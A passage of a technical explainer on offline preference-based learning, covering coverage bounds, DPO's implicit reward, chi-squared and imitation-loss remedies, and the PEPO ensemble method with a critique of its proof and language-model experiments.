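The last factor in the bound measures coverage. It is small if the comparisons cover the direction from the reference answer to the average answer of the optimal policy.

Suppose people compare answer A with B a million times and C with D a million times. All four answers appear often, but no learner could tell from these comparisons whether A is better than C. When each answer has its own feature, the answers' rewards can be ranked only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Data with scores don't need this chain, because every score uses the same scale.

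The reference v also affects the size of the penalty. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives information only about the second entry of θ. As λ shrinks, each answer's penalty grows without limit if v = 0, but stays bounded if v is the other answer's feature vector. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

Subtracting v doesn't change the policy that results from the plain fit, but it can change the one from the pessimistic fit, contrary to what they say. With C as the reference in the three-answer example, C scores exactly zero. A lost its only comparison with C, so it scores far below zero, and the pessimistic rule chooses C. The reference is in effect a default that the rule keeps until the comparisons favour something else. Their recommendation makes A the reference, which is a sensible default here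 because A appears in all 401 comparisons.

The theory requires fixed features. If the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, as in a neural network, the error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as comparisons accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does, can be a substitute.

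Their results also cover rankings of several answers. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the developers split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Fitting these pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge to the true parameters, and both work with pessimism, but fitting the whole ranking is more precise when there is plenty of data.

### Whole trajectories and general reward functions

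Someone judging the parcel robot might find it easier to compare two complete recordings than two single movements. The probability that they prefer one recording then depends on the difference between the two total rewards, and the matrix Σ is built from the differences between the summed features. The same form of bound holds if the learner knows the dynamics. But totals over H steps can differ by H times as much as single rewards, which multiplies the exponent in 1/γ by H.

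*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the linear model. Its confidence set contains the reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, and the method again chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. The number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows only polynomially, provided that the data cover that policy. The reward can depend on a whole trajectory without being a sum over steps, as when a judge approves a recording only if every parcel arrives undamaged.

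Such rewards require stronger coverage. Suppose the robot chooses between two grips at each of ten steps, and the log contains both equally often at every step. A policy that always uses grip A makes each choice only twice as often as the log does. But the sequence of ten A grips makes up 1 in 1,024 recordings, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that coverage of whole sequences is necessary, unlike in ordinary offline learning, where the data include a reward for each step. Their coverage number is never larger than the trajectory ratio and can be smaller.

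*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods because searching their confidence sets is computationally intractable with general function classes. It proposes APPO, which keeps a guarantee for these classes without an explicit confidence set.

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model itself represents the reward. The method relies on a formula for the policy that maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model π_ref:

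π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO therefore puts the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) into the model and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

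DPO is still plain maximum likelihood, so it has the same problem with C's single win. The loss keeps falling as C's probability rises relative to A's, and in the limit the policy always answers C. This happens for every positive β, so the KL penalty doesn't prevent it. A small β also magnifies ordinary errors. With β = 0.1, overestimating a reward by 0.5 multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 150.

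### Two remedies from 2024

Huang and colleagues replaced DPO's KL penalty with one based mainly on the chi-squared divergence, Σ π²/π_ref − 1, which also appears in the CDS bound. Suppose the initial model gives an answer 0.1% of the time and the new policy always gives it. The KL divergence is 6.9, but the chi-squared divergence is 999. If the recorded answers came from the initial model, answers it rarely gives are also rare in the data, so the larger penalty falls on the answers whose rewards are most uncertain.

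Liu and colleagues kept the DPO loss and added an imitation loss, which raises the probability of recorded answers. They describe the imitation loss as an implicit adversarial regulariser, meaning that it replaces the search for the worst plausible reward.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues compare the two methods in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Both have guarantees that depend on how well the data cover the comparison policy π⋆:

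C⋆ = E_x[ Σ_y π⋆(y | x)² / π_data(y | x) ]

where π_data is the distribution of the recorded answers. If π⋆ always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, C⋆ is 10. The guarantee for plain DPO depends instead on the largest such number for any policy, which is enormous if even one possible answer is rare in the data.

The chi-squared method assumes that the initial model produced the recorded answers. The imitation method needs a known policy that the data cover well. These assumptions often fail because developers train small models on answers from larger commercial models whose probabilities they can't see.

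### Taking the minimum over separately trained policies

Barla and colleagues propose a method that uses only the recorded comparisons, called Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO).

1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts that don't overlap.
2. Train one policy π_ℓ on each part with a modified DPO loss. A small positive shift in the loss makes a given win rate imply a smaller difference in reward.
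3. Compute each policy's implicit reward R_ℓ(x, y) = β( log(π_ℓ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − ζ_ℓ(x) ), where ζ_ℓ(x) is the average of the same logarithm over the answers recorded for that prompt in the other parts.
4. Give each answer the lowest of its L implicit rewards.

Subtracting ζ_ℓ is necessary because the implicit rewards of different policies can have different zero points. The final policy is the best one for the lowest reward with the usual KL penalty:

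π_out(y | x) ∝ min_ℓ [ π_ℓ(y | x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)) ]

An answer therefore gets a high probability only if all L policies favour it. The table shows this for the three-answer example with L = 3, ignoring the shift. It assumes that A wins three quarters of its comparisons with B in each part, and that C's implicit reward stays at zero for any policy trained without C.

| Answer | Policy 1 (sees C's win) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest |
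|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| C | very large | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C's lucky win can mislead only one of the three policies. If the initial model gives all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the final policy chooses A 99.6% of the time.

This also explains why PEPO can be used without knowing the data distribution. The chi-squared method uses an answer's probability under the initial model as a sign of how often the answer appears in the data. PEPO instead trains policies on different parts of the data and uses their disagreement as a sign that data are scarce.

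Barla and colleagues tested the difference on a bandit with three answers, where the best answer made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the initial model. The chi-squared method treated the best answer as uncertain and chose a worse one, while PEPO found the best answer once there was enough data. Both methods worked when the initial model matched the data distribution.

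### The 2026 theorem and a gap in its proof

The theorem covers a finite number of prompts |X| and answers |A|, with a separate table entry for every combination. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with true rewards between 0 and R_max. If L is at least 3.5·log(|X||A|²/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors,

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_out) ≤ √( C⋆ · exp(R_max) · |X||A|² / N )

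Here J_β is the expected true reward minus β times the KL divergence, and N is the number of comparisons. A second bound shrinks like 1/(βN) but requires the stronger coverage condition that π⋆ never gives an answer much more often than that answer appears in the data.

L should be no larger than necessary, because each policy learns from only 1/L of the data. The table compares the three guarantees in this finite setting, as Barla and colleagues describe them.

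| | Chi-squared penalty | Imitation loss | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge of the data | the initial model produced the answers | a policy that the data cover well | none |
| Policies beyond the finite setting | general classes | convex classes | none |
| Growth with C⋆ | √C⋆ if C⋆ is known, otherwise C⋆ | C⋆ or (C⋆)² (the paper gives both) | √C⋆ |
| Growth with the number of answers | √\|A\| | √\|A\| | \|A\| |

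The proof has to show that the lowest implicit reward is pessimistic, and this step has a gap. It assumes that if an answer wins k of its n comparisons with another answer in one part, the policy trained on that part gives it a k/(n + 2) chance of winning. If two answers have each won 5 of their 10 comparisons, each should have a 5/12 chance of beating the other. But in the Bradley–Terry model the two chances add up to 1, so a policy can't be pessimistic about both answers at once.

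The proof also fits each pair of answers separately, which is generally impossible with three answers. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, any policy that matches both rates implies that A beats C 90% of the time, even if the data show a different rate. A smaller error is in the term for the range of rewards, where the calculation gives exp(2R_max) under the square root, not exp(R_max).

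The idea behind the method is still plausible for pairs with many comparisons. Each policy overestimates a given difference about half the time. If the errors are independent, all L policies overestimate it with probability about 2^(−L), which is 12.5% for three policies. But this is a rough argument for a single pair and doesn't replace the theorem.

### Tests on language models

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. To save memory, the policies shared one frozen network and differed only in their low-rank adapters. Another language model with 70 billion parameters judged whether the trained models' answers to 805 prompts were better than the initial model's.

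DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons didn't solve this, because the loss was a poor guide to answer quality. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, with three policies on Llama and two on both 7-billion-parameter models, where adding more policies lowered the win rate. The table shows win rates in percent after each method's best pass, with standard errors of at most 1.6 points.

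| Initial model | PEPO | Chi-squared penalty | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The experiments used two to four policies, far fewer than the theorem requires. With 1,000 prompts, ten possible answers to each and δ = 0.05, it requires 51. With three policies, the lemma behind that number guarantees pessimism about a given pair with a probability of only 58%. For realistic answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities, so the bound is useless and the required number of policies rises to about 7,600.

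The shift in the loss was also a constant 0.1 instead of depending on the counts, though changing it made little difference. Finally, most tests took the minimum for each token rather than for the whole answer. The exact method draws an answer from one policy and accepts it only if the others give it enough probability. As training went on, it rejected almost every answer, and one evaluation took about 80 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the token version. The token version is more pessimistic, but Barla and colleagues don't bound the extra error this causes.

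PEPO's lead over the other two methods is still much larger than the standard errors, although these cover only variation between prompts, and every run used the same random seed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism because it leaves out an ensemble that averages the same policies, which might also have done better than a single policy.

### Ensembles trained on the same comparisons

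The argument for PEPO depends on training each policy on different data, which most reward ensembles, including the standard ones of Coste and colleagues, don't do. In the three-answer example, every member of such an ensemble would be trained on C's win and could rank C first. If they all did, C would also have the highest minimum reward. Different starting weights may still produce some disagreement about C, but none of these theorems shows that it would be large enough.

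Splitting the data among five members would leave each with a fifth of the comparisons, making every reward model less accurate. Barla and colleagues suggest that partly overlapping parts might use the data better, but they leave this for future work. Training PEPO takes about as much computing in total as training one policy on all the data. However, its output combines several policies, so developers can't use it as the starting point for further training.

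The confidence-set theorems justify subtracting an uncertainty calculated from fixed features, as a Bayesian last layer does, but they don't cover penalties based on the spread of several neural networks' predictions. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem is to prove a guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

Even such a guarantee would not cover a bias that annotators share, because splitting the data leaves the bias in every part. The "true" reward in these theorems is whatever explains the annotators' choices, so if annotators favour length, a policy could satisfy the guarantee and still write answers that are too long.
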